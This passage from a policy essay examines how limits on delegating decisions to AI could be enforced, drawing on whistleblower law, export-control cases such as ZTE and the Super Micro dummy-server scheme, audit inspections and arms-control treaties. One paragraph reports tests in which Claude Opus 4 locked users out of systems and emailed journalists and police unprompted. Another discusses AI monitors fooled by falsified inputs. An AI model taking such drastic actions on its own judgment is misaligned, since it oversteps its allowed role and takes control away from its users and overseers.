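California's general whistleblower law would already protect a clinician who reported that a health plan's model was deciding medical necessity, because SB 1120 makes that illegal. Before SB 1120, the law would not have applied, because the clinician would have been reporting a legal business practice. A legislature that limits delegation to AI therefore also extends whistleblower protection, possibly without intending to.

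A limit that exists only in a contract or company policy doesn't have this effect. If the insurer had promised a group of hospitals that clinicians would review every denial, breaking the promise would be a breach of contract, which most whistleblower laws don't cover. Companies listed on a stock exchange are a partial exception. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect their employees when a disclosure concerns fraud on shareholders or a violation of SEC rules. The Act might protect an employee who reported that a listed insurer had falsely told investors its doctors reviewed every denial.

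Military users are beginning to get attention too. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House proposal from May for a US Defense Department program to report and track AI incidents, with protected disclosures. The details are vague, and a commander's approvals made in twenty seconds might not count as an incident unless a strike went visibly wrong.

### False and malicious reports

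An employee passed over for promotion may invent a violation, and a competitor may encourage someone to do so. Offering rewards for reports adds another motive to invent one. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the chance of a reward led to more frivolous suits in health care, but their evidence covers only that industry and one kind of lawsuit.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If a regulator punishes compliant insurers too, compliance loses some of its value. In the inspection game, nominal review gained the insurer $4 million and the penalty was $16 million, so the insurer complied if the detection probability p was above 20 percent. If the regulator also wrongly punishes compliant insurers with probability f, the insurer complies only if

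p > 0.2 + 0.8f.

p has to exceed 24 percent if f is 5 percent, and 40 percent, twice the original figure, if f is 25 percent.

A tip should therefore start an investigation but never be enough to prove a violation. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that someone can confirm independently. Violations of delegation limits are fairly easy to confirm because a tip can direct the inspector to evidence that already exists. If a clinician reports that managers approve whole pages of drafts on the last day of each quarter, the inspector can request that day's records, compare the number of decisions with the number of clinicians on shift, and ask the technicians about the button. These checks would usually expose a false accusation within days.

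Claims about what someone was thinking are much harder to check. A clinician who reports that colleagues don't really think about the files may be right, mistaken or vindictive, and the log will look the same in each case. Planting errors in the files could help show whether the report is true.

The regulator should not dismiss a report because the person who made it has a grudge. At least a third of the people in Beri and Baker's sample had one, and their reports were among the successful cases. The law should punish only people who knowingly lie. Penalizing honest mistakes would silence a clinician who is 80 percent sure of a violation, and the regulator needs such reports. The regulator should also keep the name of the accused confidential until it finds evidence of wrongdoing, since a public investigation can ruin a manager who did nothing wrong.

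### When few people are left to report

The most serious problem for insider reporting is automation itself. Suppose each of N people who know about a violation reports it in a given year with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| People who know (N) | Chance of a report in a year if q = 0.5% | Chance if q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 78% | 99.8% |
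| 100 | 39% | 87% |
| 30 | 14% | 45% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% |

A large workforce makes secrecy difficult even if almost nobody is willing to talk. But when the insurer replaces 300 reviewers with a model and ten people to supervise it, the chance of a report falls from 78 to 5 percent, because delegation removes most of the people who could report it. To restore the original 78 percent, each of the ten would need a 14 percent chance of reporting per year, about 28 times as high as before. Rewards and protection might raise that probability a good deal, but probably not that much.

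The figure for 300 people is also optimistic, because employees of the same company share the same fears. Suppose there is an even chance that the company is so intimidating that nobody would ever report, and otherwise each person reports with probability 1 percent. The average is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of a report from 300 people falls from 78 to 48 percent. The chance for ten people hardly changes. But an employer can choose people for loyalty and pay them well far more easily with ten than with 300. Most of Beri and Baker's cases came from organizations with more than 10,000 employees, so they provide little evidence about what people do in a team of ten.

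An insurer can reduce the number of potential witnesses by cutting staff, but the cuts will show up on the payroll. If it dismisses most of the 25 clinicians it needs, it will fail the staffing calculation. The limit can therefore keep some witnesses in place, and the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Rotating staff would also add witnesses. If ten new people took over the supervising jobs each year, 50 people would know about the practice by the fifth year. If former staff were as willing to report as current ones, the chance of a report that year would be 22 percent instead of 5. The strike-approval case has no equivalent of the payroll check, because a treaty that requires one commander's approval doesn't require a larger staff.

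People outside the organization are another possible source. The insurer's model may need only ten supervisors, but it still sends denials to thousands of patients and hospitals. They have a reason to complain, but they don't know how the insurer made the decision. A patient can say that a denial ignored an important test result, but a careful clinician might have made the same mistake. Complaints are more useful in bulk. If hundreds of hospitals report denials that overlook the same kind of document, the inspector has a good idea of where to look. But few people may complain. New York City's hiring law drew two complaints in two years. The supplier's engineers may know more, especially if they can see how quickly the insurer's staff approve drafts, but their employer wants to keep the insurer as a customer.

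The remaining option is to have the AI report violations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) showed that a model might do this without being told to. In tests where users committed serious wrongdoing and the model had access to computer tools and was instructed to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic presented this as behavior to be wary of, and the guidance it published for Claude in January 2026 asked the model to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now.

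A legislature could require something more limited, such as a monitoring model at every insurer that alerts the regulator to signs of nominal review. Such a model can check every decision and, unlike an employee, has no career to risk by reporting. But the insurer controls the data it receives. If the approval software falsely reports that each review took ten minutes, the monitor has no way to detect it. An insurer that could choose its monitor would choose a lenient one, and suppliers would compete to provide it, so the regulator would have to select the model and check that nobody had altered it.

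A thousand copies of the same AI model are closer to one human witness than to a thousand, because an excuse that keeps one copy from reporting a violation will probably keep the rest from reporting it too. But more copies still produce more false alarms, as happens when an AI checks every record for the inspector. Someone could also trigger an alert deliberately by slipping a forged memo into a patient's file.

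A limit on delegation would also be questionable if it required letting a model decide whether to accuse people of breaking the law. It would be better for the model to send its alerts to an official at the regulator, who would decide whether to investigate. That official would want to ask somebody at the insurer what had happened, but might find only ten people there, all of whom had helped run the system.

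## Checking compliance in other countries and the record of export controls

The official can question those ten people if they work in the same country. If the insurer has moved them abroad, the official needs another government's permission to enter the building, and staff who talk to the official may have no legal protection. Export controls are the closest precedent, because governments that restrict the sale of a product also try to find out what foreign buyers do with it.

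### How export controls follow a product abroad

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies do most of the checking. The buyer signs an end-use statement, which sets out who will use the product, where and for what, and usually includes a promise not to resell it without permission. For most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, China's Ministry of Commerce issues the statement.

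The exporter then screens the buyer against government lists. The best known is the Entity List. Buyers on it can't receive controlled American goods without a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. Exporters also have to watch for warning signs, and they can't claim ignorance later if they ignore one. One example in BIS's guidance is a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.

Many exporters have an internal compliance program, with training, regular audits and staff who can hold a shipment. BIS generally recommends these programs without requiring them, and takes them into account when it sets a penalty. It requires exporters to keep transaction records for five years. An exporter that discovers its own violation can disclose it in return for a smaller penalty. Since 2023, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as grounds for a larger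 penalty.

All of this depends on what companies write down or choose to reveal. The government looks for itself only through end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is in the place the buyer declared and is being used as declared. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the year to September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates did about 88 percent. BIS had roughly a dozen such officers in 2024. If that number stayed the same, each would have averaged about 135 checks in the year.

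The number of officers is probably rising. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) estimates $239 million, about twice the 2024 figure, for defense-related work, which includes overseas enforcement. Congress has also required BIS to report on its checks every year, under a law described in Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

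The checks still cover very little of the trade. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks on 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or one for every 14,600 exports. If every export had the same 1 in 14,600 chance of a check, the inspection game implies that it would take a fine of about $1.5 billion to deter a company that gained $100,000 from an illegal sale. An illegal export is much more likely than that to be checked, because most of the exports were harmless and BIS picks the ones that look risky. But checks this rare can't deter many people without help from tips, customs data and banks.

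BIS also neglected some of the checks it had approved. The auditors found 99 of the 642 still open in its case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Officers had done most of the other 76, but their colleagues hadn't rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. Half of these cases had waited more than a year. As a result, BIS left the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks off a watch list meant to bring closer scrutiny of their next purchases. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system can't send reminders. A separate Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) audit of controls on Russia and Belarus found that BIS hadn't documented its process for end-use checks.

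### Checks that need the host's permission

An American officer has no right to enter a warehouse in Shanghai. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, BIS asks China's Ministry of Commerce to arrange each visit, and Chinese officials accompany the officer. The ministry can delay a visit for months, which gives the buyer time to prepare. BIS rates a check "unverified" if the officer can't complete it, for example because the buyer won't cooperate or the officer can't get into the building.

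For years, failure to complete a check had few automatic consequences. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, it would start moving the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes American exporters more cautious. If the check was still blocked after another 60 days, BIS would start moving the buyer to the Entity List. That December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List because China had allowed the checks, and added nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not.

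The auditors' figures are consistent with this account. BIS did 62 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in the year to September 2022 and 238 in the following year. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions in that second year, so the new policy doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, a limit on AI delegation should include a similar rule, under which an organization loses something if inspectors can't get in by a fixed date, whoever is to blame for the delay. Otherwise a friendly government can protect the organization indefinitely by delaying its replies to inspection requests.

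### How ZTE deceived its own lawyers

In 2010 ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, agreed to build phone networks in Iran. The networks needed American parts, which ZTE couldn't legally send there without a US licence, and it never applied for one. ZTE admitted what it did instead in the *Factual Resume*, the Justice Department's statement of facts supporting the company's 2017 guilty plea.

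ZTE planned to buy and ship the parts through a small trading firm, which it called an "isolation company". But the firm had no track record, so ZTE shipped the parts itself, hidden among its own products. It didn't specifically identify the parts on the customs forms, but it listed them on the packing lists inside the containers.

In March 2012 Reuters reported on one of the Iranian contracts after seeing its packing list, which ran to 907 pages and named products from several American companies, according to Dawn. The people unpacking the boxes needed the list to know what was in them, so a false one would have disrupted ZTE's own project. ZTE could leave items off a customs form, which was only for officials, without causing that problem. Inspectors of delegation limits should look for documents that the organization needs to be accurate for its own purposes.

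BIS and the FBI began investigating, and ZTE stopped sending new American equipment that summer. By late 2013 its senior managers had decided to resume shipments, this time through a larger isolation company. ZTE's contract with this company required it to obey American export law, although the purpose of the arrangement was to break that law.

ZTE told its outside lawyers that its Iranian business was over. The lawyers did not know this was false and repeated it to the Justice Department at six meetings between August 2014 and March 2016. They had also brought in forensic accountants to search ZTE's computer systems and calculate its sales to Iran. When the lawyers asked for wider access in January 2016, the chief executive told managers to hide the recent sales, and about 13 employees removed them from the databases. ZTE set these employees' email accounts to delete everything each night.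 The employees also signed a nondisclosure agreement with a penalty of 1 million renminbi, about $150,000, according to the Commerce and Justice Departments' (2017) settlement announcement.

The hidden shipments contained about $9 million of the $32 million in American goods that ZTE sent to Iran, so the accountants' total left out more than a quarter. Running their own queries wouldn't have helped, because the data was gone. If ZTE had been required to send an outside party a hash of each order as it came in, the gaps would have been obvious.

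An insider helped expose the first round of shipments. Ashley Yablon, the general counsel of ZTE's American subsidiary, told the FBI in May 2012 that ZTE officials had discussed shredding documents. An affidavit containing this account leaked, and Yablon's family went into hiding. According to ClearanceJobs' *ZTE Whistleblower Shares Story on FBI Raid* (2023), whistleblower protections didn't apply to Yablon's case.

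ZTE disclosed the second round itself. In March 2016 the Commerce Department blocked American exports to ZTE, and on 6 April ZTE had its lawyers tell prosecutors that senior managers had lied to them. The statement of facts doesn't explain why ZTE came forward. The most likely reason is the threat to its supply, since ZTE could hardly make its products without American parts.

ZTE agreed to pay $892 million, with another $300 million suspended, and to accept an independent compliance monitor for three years, according to the Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions*. The plea agreement made an exception for Chinese law on state secrets, and one lawyer told IndustryWeek that the exception could cover practically everything. In 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied again, this time about disciplining the employees involved, and cut off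 its supplies. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. To regain its supplies, it paid another $1 billion, replaced its board and took on a compliance team chosen by the department.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

A more recent case concerns the end-use check itself. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The account below is the prosecutors', from the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

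According to the indictment described in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user, but a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. When Super Micro's compliance staff held shipments and began audits, two of the defendants worked to get the holds lifted. One of them, a manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if the buyer had enough room for its servers.

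For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of nonworking replicas of the servers. The real servers were already in China. The conspirators reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before the inspectors came, a broker and a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas and their boxes. A surveillance camera filmed them doing it.

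Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, and, according to the indictment, also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

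If the account is right, an inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers would have found everything in order, but plugging in one randomly chosen server would have exposed the dummies. The camera also recorded the preparations, which a visitor arriving on the day could not have seen. An inspector at an insurer's office should likewise make the review process do something that a staged version can't, such as catch a planted error, and should collect records from the weeks before anyone knew about the visit.

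### What carries over to AI services

A company that sells access to an AI model could take on many of an exporter's duties. The table applies them to the supplier of the insurer's model.

| Export-control tool | Version for a delegation limit | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| End-use statement | The insurer declares that the model only drafts denials and that clinicians decide them | The insurer lies |
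| Screening | The supplier checks whether a regulator has penalized the customer for nominal review | The customer buys through a new affiliate |
| Compliance program | The supplier's staff can suspend a suspicious account | Sales managers overrule them |
| Records | The supplier logs each draft and each action the model takes | Nothing from inside the insurer's office reaches the log |
| Self-disclosure | The insurer reports its own lapses in return for a smaller fine | The insurer doesn't expect to get caught |
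| End-use check | An inspector visits and watches clinicians work | Everyone behaves during the visit |

The first row has a modest precedent. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review the model's output before it becomes final in some high-risk uses, including decisions on insurance claims. Since 2025 this has applied only where the output goes to consumers. A legislature could require suppliers to ask for a promise of such review from every customer in a regulated field and to report signs that a customer has broken it.

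How much a supplier can see depends on how the customer uses the model. If the insurer uses the model as an agent that sends the denial letters, the supplier's log may show the model calling the mailing system seconds after finishing the draft, too soon for a ten-minute review to have taken place. If the model only returns text, the supplier sees 240,000 files go in and 240,000 drafts come out, but can't tell whether anyone read the drafts. Some customers also negotiate terms under which the supplier keeps no data, and if an insurer runs an open-weight model on its own server, no supplier can monitor its use.

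Suppliers have little reason to look hard for violations, since they could lose a customer by reporting one to the regulator. Export law deals with this by holding exporters liable when they ignore warning signs. The same rule could work for AI suppliers if the signs were specific, such as an agent with permission to send denials by itself.

But the analogy with export controls fails once the goods arrive. An inspector can count servers, check their serial numbers and switch them on. A diverted server stays missing, so even a later inspection can detect the diversion. A sham review of an AI's work leaves no such physical evidence, so end-use checks on delegation would have to examine how people work, which is harder to do in a foreign country, through an interpreter and with a host official in the room.

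### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

Accounting regulators have had to gain this kind of access. Hundreds of Chinese companies sell shares in the United States, and American law requires the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors, to inspect the firms that audit them. For more than a decade China refused to allow these inspections, citing sovereignty and state secrecy. Investors kept buying the shares, and the companies and their auditors faced few consequences.

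The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 changed that by requiring the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two. The ban threatened the companies, which had far more to lose than their auditors. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities, and in December it announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its earlier findings that it lacked such access, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

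The terms were a good model for any inspector. TMTPost reports that the PCAOB chose which firms to inspect without consulting the Chinese government, saw complete, unredacted audit papers, kept what it needed and could take testimony from everyone involved in the audits. The board's chair also warned, in a statement reposted by Caproasia, that if there was any obstruction, the board would consider a new finding immediately instead of waiting for the next yearly review.

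The board published its first inspection results in May 2023. It found unacceptable deficiencies at both firms it inspected, KPMG in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong (Prentice and Price, Reuters). Seven of the eight audits reviewed had such deficiencies (Nicodemus, Compliance Week), compared with 26 percent for the Big Four in the United States in 2022 (CLS Blue Sky Blog). Eight audits are too few for a precise comparison, since the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The board's chair told reporters that such rates are usual when it first inspects a country (CFO Dive). That is believable, and it suggests that audits are often poor when no outsider checks them.

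The PCAOB has so far kept its access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. It lists inspection reports from December 2025 on Da Hua, a mainland Chinese firm, and on BDO's Hong Kong firm, and one from January 2026 on KPMG in Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2026). In July 2025 the board also permanently barred a Hong Kong firm and its only partner over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

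The American side may now be the weaker one, because its enforcement has slowed and a right to inspect achieves little if nobody expects the inspector to act on its findings. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 66 actions against foreign audit firms from 2022 to 2025, more than half of all such actions in the board's history. But after its chair left in July 2025, the board completed only five auditing actions of any kind in the rest of the year, compared with 28 earlier in the year.

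### Insiders whom the law does not reach

A clinician or engineer abroad may know exactly how an insurer makes its decisions but be unable to report it safely. Meng-Lin Liu, for example, lived in Taiwan and was a compliance officer for the Chinese healthcare business of Siemens, the German engineering company. Liu told superiors that colleagues were inflating prices and paying kickbacks to sell medical equipment in China and North Korea. According to Liu, Siemens responded by reducing the job's duties and then ending Liu's employment. Liu later reported the matter to the SEC and sued in New York.

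The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's rewards, also bans retaliation. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled against Liu because Congress had not stated that this ban applied abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. Siemens had shares listed in New York, but everything else in the case had happened abroad, and the court considered the listing too slight a connection to the United States.

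A month after the ruling, the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million to a whistleblower living in a foreign country. The United States will therefore pay a person abroad for a tip but won't necessarily protect that person's job. A delegation limit could close part of this gap by stating explicitly that its ban on retaliation covers the insurer's affiliates and contractors in any country. A court could then order the insurer to pay damages from its domestic assets, even if it couldn't make a foreign affiliate rehire someone.

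Another country's law may also forbid the reporting channel. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously. When the French subsidiaries of McDonald's and Exide, a battery maker, proposed hotlines for this in 2005, France's data protection authority refused to approve them, so the companies could not comply with both countries' rules. The authority objected that anonymity invited slander, that accused employees might not learn of the accusation, and that the companies were setting up an organized system for workers to denounce one another.

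The authority offered a compromise that December. It allowed hotlines that covered a limited range of subjects, mainly accounting and bribery, and that discouraged anonymous reports without banning them. EU countries may still set their own rules on anonymous reports. Anyone drafting a delegation limit for several countries should therefore first agree on the rules for reporting channels with the local privacy regulators, and have excessive delegation added to the list of permitted subjects.

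### Moving the decision abroad

These gaps would let the insurer evade inspection. It could close its review department and sign a contract with an affiliate in a country that doesn't admit foreign inspectors. It would send the affiliate the day's claims every night and the next morning receive a list of denials, each with a clinician's name. The inspector at home would find only a contract, an invoice and the list, with no review queue, clinicians or model to examine. Secrecy or privacy law in the affiliate's country might prevent even a willing affiliate from handing over anything else.

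Article 2 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this. It covers organizations based in the EU that use AI systems, as well as providers and users in other countries if the system's output is used in the EU. If the welfare ministry belonged to a member state and the contractor calculated its fraud scores overseas, the act would still apply to the contractor because the scores would be used in the EU.

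But the contractor could argue that it exports human decisions, not a system's output, because one of its employees approves each score. The European court's reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that judges would look at who really decides, but the evidence they would need would be in the contractor's office. A fine is also hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in the EU. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the law doesn't cover the commander's twenty seconds.

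A better approach is to base the duty on where the affected people live and place it on the company that deals with them. An insurer would then be responsible for any decision about a patient who lives in the country, wherever that decision was made. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act offers a model for access. Since January 2025 it has required banks and insurers to include rights of inspection and audit, for themselves and their regulators, in contracts with technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. A delegation limit could require insurers to include the same rights in contracts with any company that reviews claims for them, and forbid them from sending claims to a country that blocks inspections or audits.

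The insurer should also have to keep the decision records in its home country and send the hashes to the regulator as before. If it couldn't produce a valid record for a denial, the denial would be void and it would have to pay the claim. Its affiliate's secrecy would then cost the insurer money, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove what happened abroad.

The affiliate's invoice can also help an inspector judge whether the required review is being done. If the limit requires 40,000 hours of review a year and the affiliate charges $400,000, the insurer is paying $10 an hour for licensed clinicians, their offices and the software, which is implausibly low almost anywhere. But an affiliate can charge an artificial price for tax reasons, so the inspector should ask for its payroll before drawing a conclusion.

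### Who inspects under treaties

Governments could also agree to let inspectors in. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper distinguishes between treaties under which states inspect each other, those that create a new inspection body, and those that use an existing body's inspectors.

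In 95 percent of treaties between two states, the states inspect each other. Treaties among many states use an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Two governments can arrange visits to each other, but a hundred governments would need thousands of separate arrangements. An accused state can also dismiss a rival's findings as politics more easily than an institution's. Institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

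The most thorough bilateral example comes from the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while their counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked because missiles had to leave through a gate, but a comparable checkpoint for decisions has to be built. The scheme for recording strikes is meant to provide one by making the console send a hash to the weapon. A treaty body could collect those hashes continuously and visit only when something looked wrong.

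Inspections also last only as long as every party allows them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both promised to stay within the treaty's limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to confirm that the other was doing so.

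The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections are also a warning, because states have never used them even though the accused state has no right to refuse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the general disuse of such rights to politics. A government has to make a public accusation, and governments avoid this when a great power backs the suspected violator. Syria, which used chemical weapons and had Russia's support, fits this explanation. States may also hold back because they fear a challenge in return or would have to reveal how they learned of the violation.

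They propose an automatic trigger based on signs of unusual computing activity, drawn from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, so that no state has to accuse another. These signs would be little help in determining who makes decisions, but a treaty on strikes could use other triggers. If a registered weapon fired and no hash of a command arrived within a day, or if recorded reviews took less than an agreed time on average, a visit would follow without a vote. States would argue about the thresholds before signing, which is better than arguing afterwards about whether to accuse an ally of Russia or the United States.

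Andersson Sundén and colleagues also worry about staffing, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap should matter less for verifying delegation limits, which mainly requires auditors, clinicians and former officers, with a few engineers to check the recording software.

### Market access, mutual recognition and asylum

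Where no treaty exists, a large economy's strongest tool is to make access to its market depend on inspection, as the United States did with Chinese companies' shares. This is of little use to a small country that foreign companies could leave without losing much revenue, or against an organization that sells nothing abroad, such as a welfare ministry or an army. The threat also has to be believable. Congress could threaten to delist Chinese companies because American investors had other shares to buy, but a threat to expel the only insurer in a region would be harder to believe because patients would suffer.

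Mutual recognition is a less intrusive approach, in which each country inspects the organizations on its own territory and accepts the other's reports. The United States and the EU have done this since 2019 for most factories that make human medicines. Local inspectors speak the language and can demand documents under local law, and companies avoid duplicate visits. But the arrangement is only as reliable as the weaker regulator. An American regulator that relied on the German regulator BaFin to investigate Wirecard in 2019 would have been poorly served, because BaFin filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported suspected fraud at the company. Each side should therefore be able to repeat a random share of the other's inspections, like the back-checks in Gujarat. The two countries would first have to agree on what counts as a human decision.

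A country can offer safety to foreign whistleblowers without their government's cooperation, and this may be the only option when that government is hostile. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States grant S visas to foreign AI whistleblowers. These visas are for informants who help with criminal and terrorism cases, and the law caps them at 250 a year. Asylum is a poor substitute. Applicants usually have to reach the country first and show a danger of persecution on grounds such as political opinion, and losing a job for exposing nominal review would not normally qualify.

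A visa is also valuable enough to tempt people to invent a violation. The regulator could limit the harm from false reports by granting the visa only after confirming part of the account against the hashes it already holds. An officer who reviews strikes would take a much greater risk by reporting than a clinician at the insurer's foreign affiliate, since the officer's government could bring treason charges and punish relatives who stayed behind.

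## Judging a clean result when violations may be hidden

When an inspector finds no violations, the organization may have obeyed the limit or hidden its violations well. How strongly a clean result indicates compliance depends partly on who would be hiding violations. A clinician can hide AI use from the insurer, the insurer's managers can deceive an auditor, and a government can deceive the other parties to a treaty. Each controls different evidence, so a check that fails against one may still work against another.

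### Staff who hide AI use from their employer

Suppose a clinician photographs each patient's file with a phone, asks a public chatbot whether to approve the denial, and enters whatever it answers. The insurer's log shows that a licensed clinician opened the record, spent ten minutes on it and typed a reason. The chief medical officer can certify in good faith that a clinician decided the claim, when in fact a model unknown to both the insurer and the regulator decided it.

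Security specialists call unsanctioned use of this kind shadow AI. Estimates of how common it is vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different questions. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 25,000 people, in which almost one in ten UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* cites a Microsoft figure of 71 percent for UK employees, but this includes anyone who has used a tool their employer had not approved. That category is much larger because many employers have never approved or banned any tools. Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) reports that 34 percent of professionals, and about 27 percent of those in government, admit to using tools their organization has not sanctioned.

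For a larger study, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57 percent had not been transparent about using AI at work or had avoided revealing it.

All of these figures are self-reported, and people who fear for their jobs may lie even in a survey. Claims Journal also cites Cyberhaven, a security firm that tracks data movements at hundreds of companies and found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts. But neither the surveys nor the tracking data measure delegation, since a welfare official who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter counts the same as one who asks it whether to stop someone's payments.

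When staff use a chatbot on their own phones, permission checks and decision records fail first, because the AI never touches the employer's systems. Blocking websites helps only on the employer's devices. Employers do catch some people. Claims Journal describes a member of staff at Gloucestershire Police who lost their job after using personal accounts to get around blocked sites. But a lawyer quoted in the article says employers often have no evidence when staff use a chatbot on their own phones. Planted errors are also less useful than usual, since the chatbot may spot them.

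It may work better to ask the staff in a way that protects them. In a method called randomized response, each official tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the inspector can estimate how many officials have let a chatbot decide a case:

share who have done it = 2 × share who answer "yes" − 1.

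If 60 percent of 1,000 officials answer "yes", about 20 percent have done it, give or take six percentage points. With 25 clinicians, the margin would be nearly 40 points, so a small office needs interviews instead. An inspector could ask clinicians to explain a recent decision without using their phones, and could promise not to give their names to the insurer.

Employers can also reduce the temptation to use unapproved AI by providing an approved tool. Butler argues that bans tend to make people hide their AI use more, and 28 percent of respondents told Microsoft that their company provided no approved option. An insurer could offer its clinicians an assistant that looks up medical terms and logs every question, which would make at least some of the use visible.

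Violations can also stay hidden without anyone concealing them. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that escape human control. They found that people review an AI agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A clinician to whom this has happened would honestly deny it. Planted errors would work well here if the inspector repeated them every few months, because a falling catch rate would reveal the change even if the clinicians hadn't noticed it.

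### Managers who deceive auditors

Managers who are hiding violations can change the recording software, open a second claims system and coach the staff. Checks that rely on the company's own records are the first to fail, along with certifications, because the people who sign them are the ones lying. Wirecard and ZTE both deceived professionals who relied on evidence the companies had prepared. Managers have less control over hospitals' lists of unpaid claims, the payroll company's figures and former employees.

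Detected frauds can't show how often such deception succeeds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large American listed companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After Enron failed, they all had to find new auditors, who feared inheriting another scandal. Journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for fraud.

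The paper compares frauds that came to light at these companies after November 2001 with those that came to light at other large companies. It counts only frauds that had begun before then, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then

share of frauds normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients.

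University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that about three times as much fraud was detected at the former Andersen clients. The paper's best estimate is that 33 percent of frauds are normally detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. It also estimates that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are mostly alleged frauds, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a verdict.

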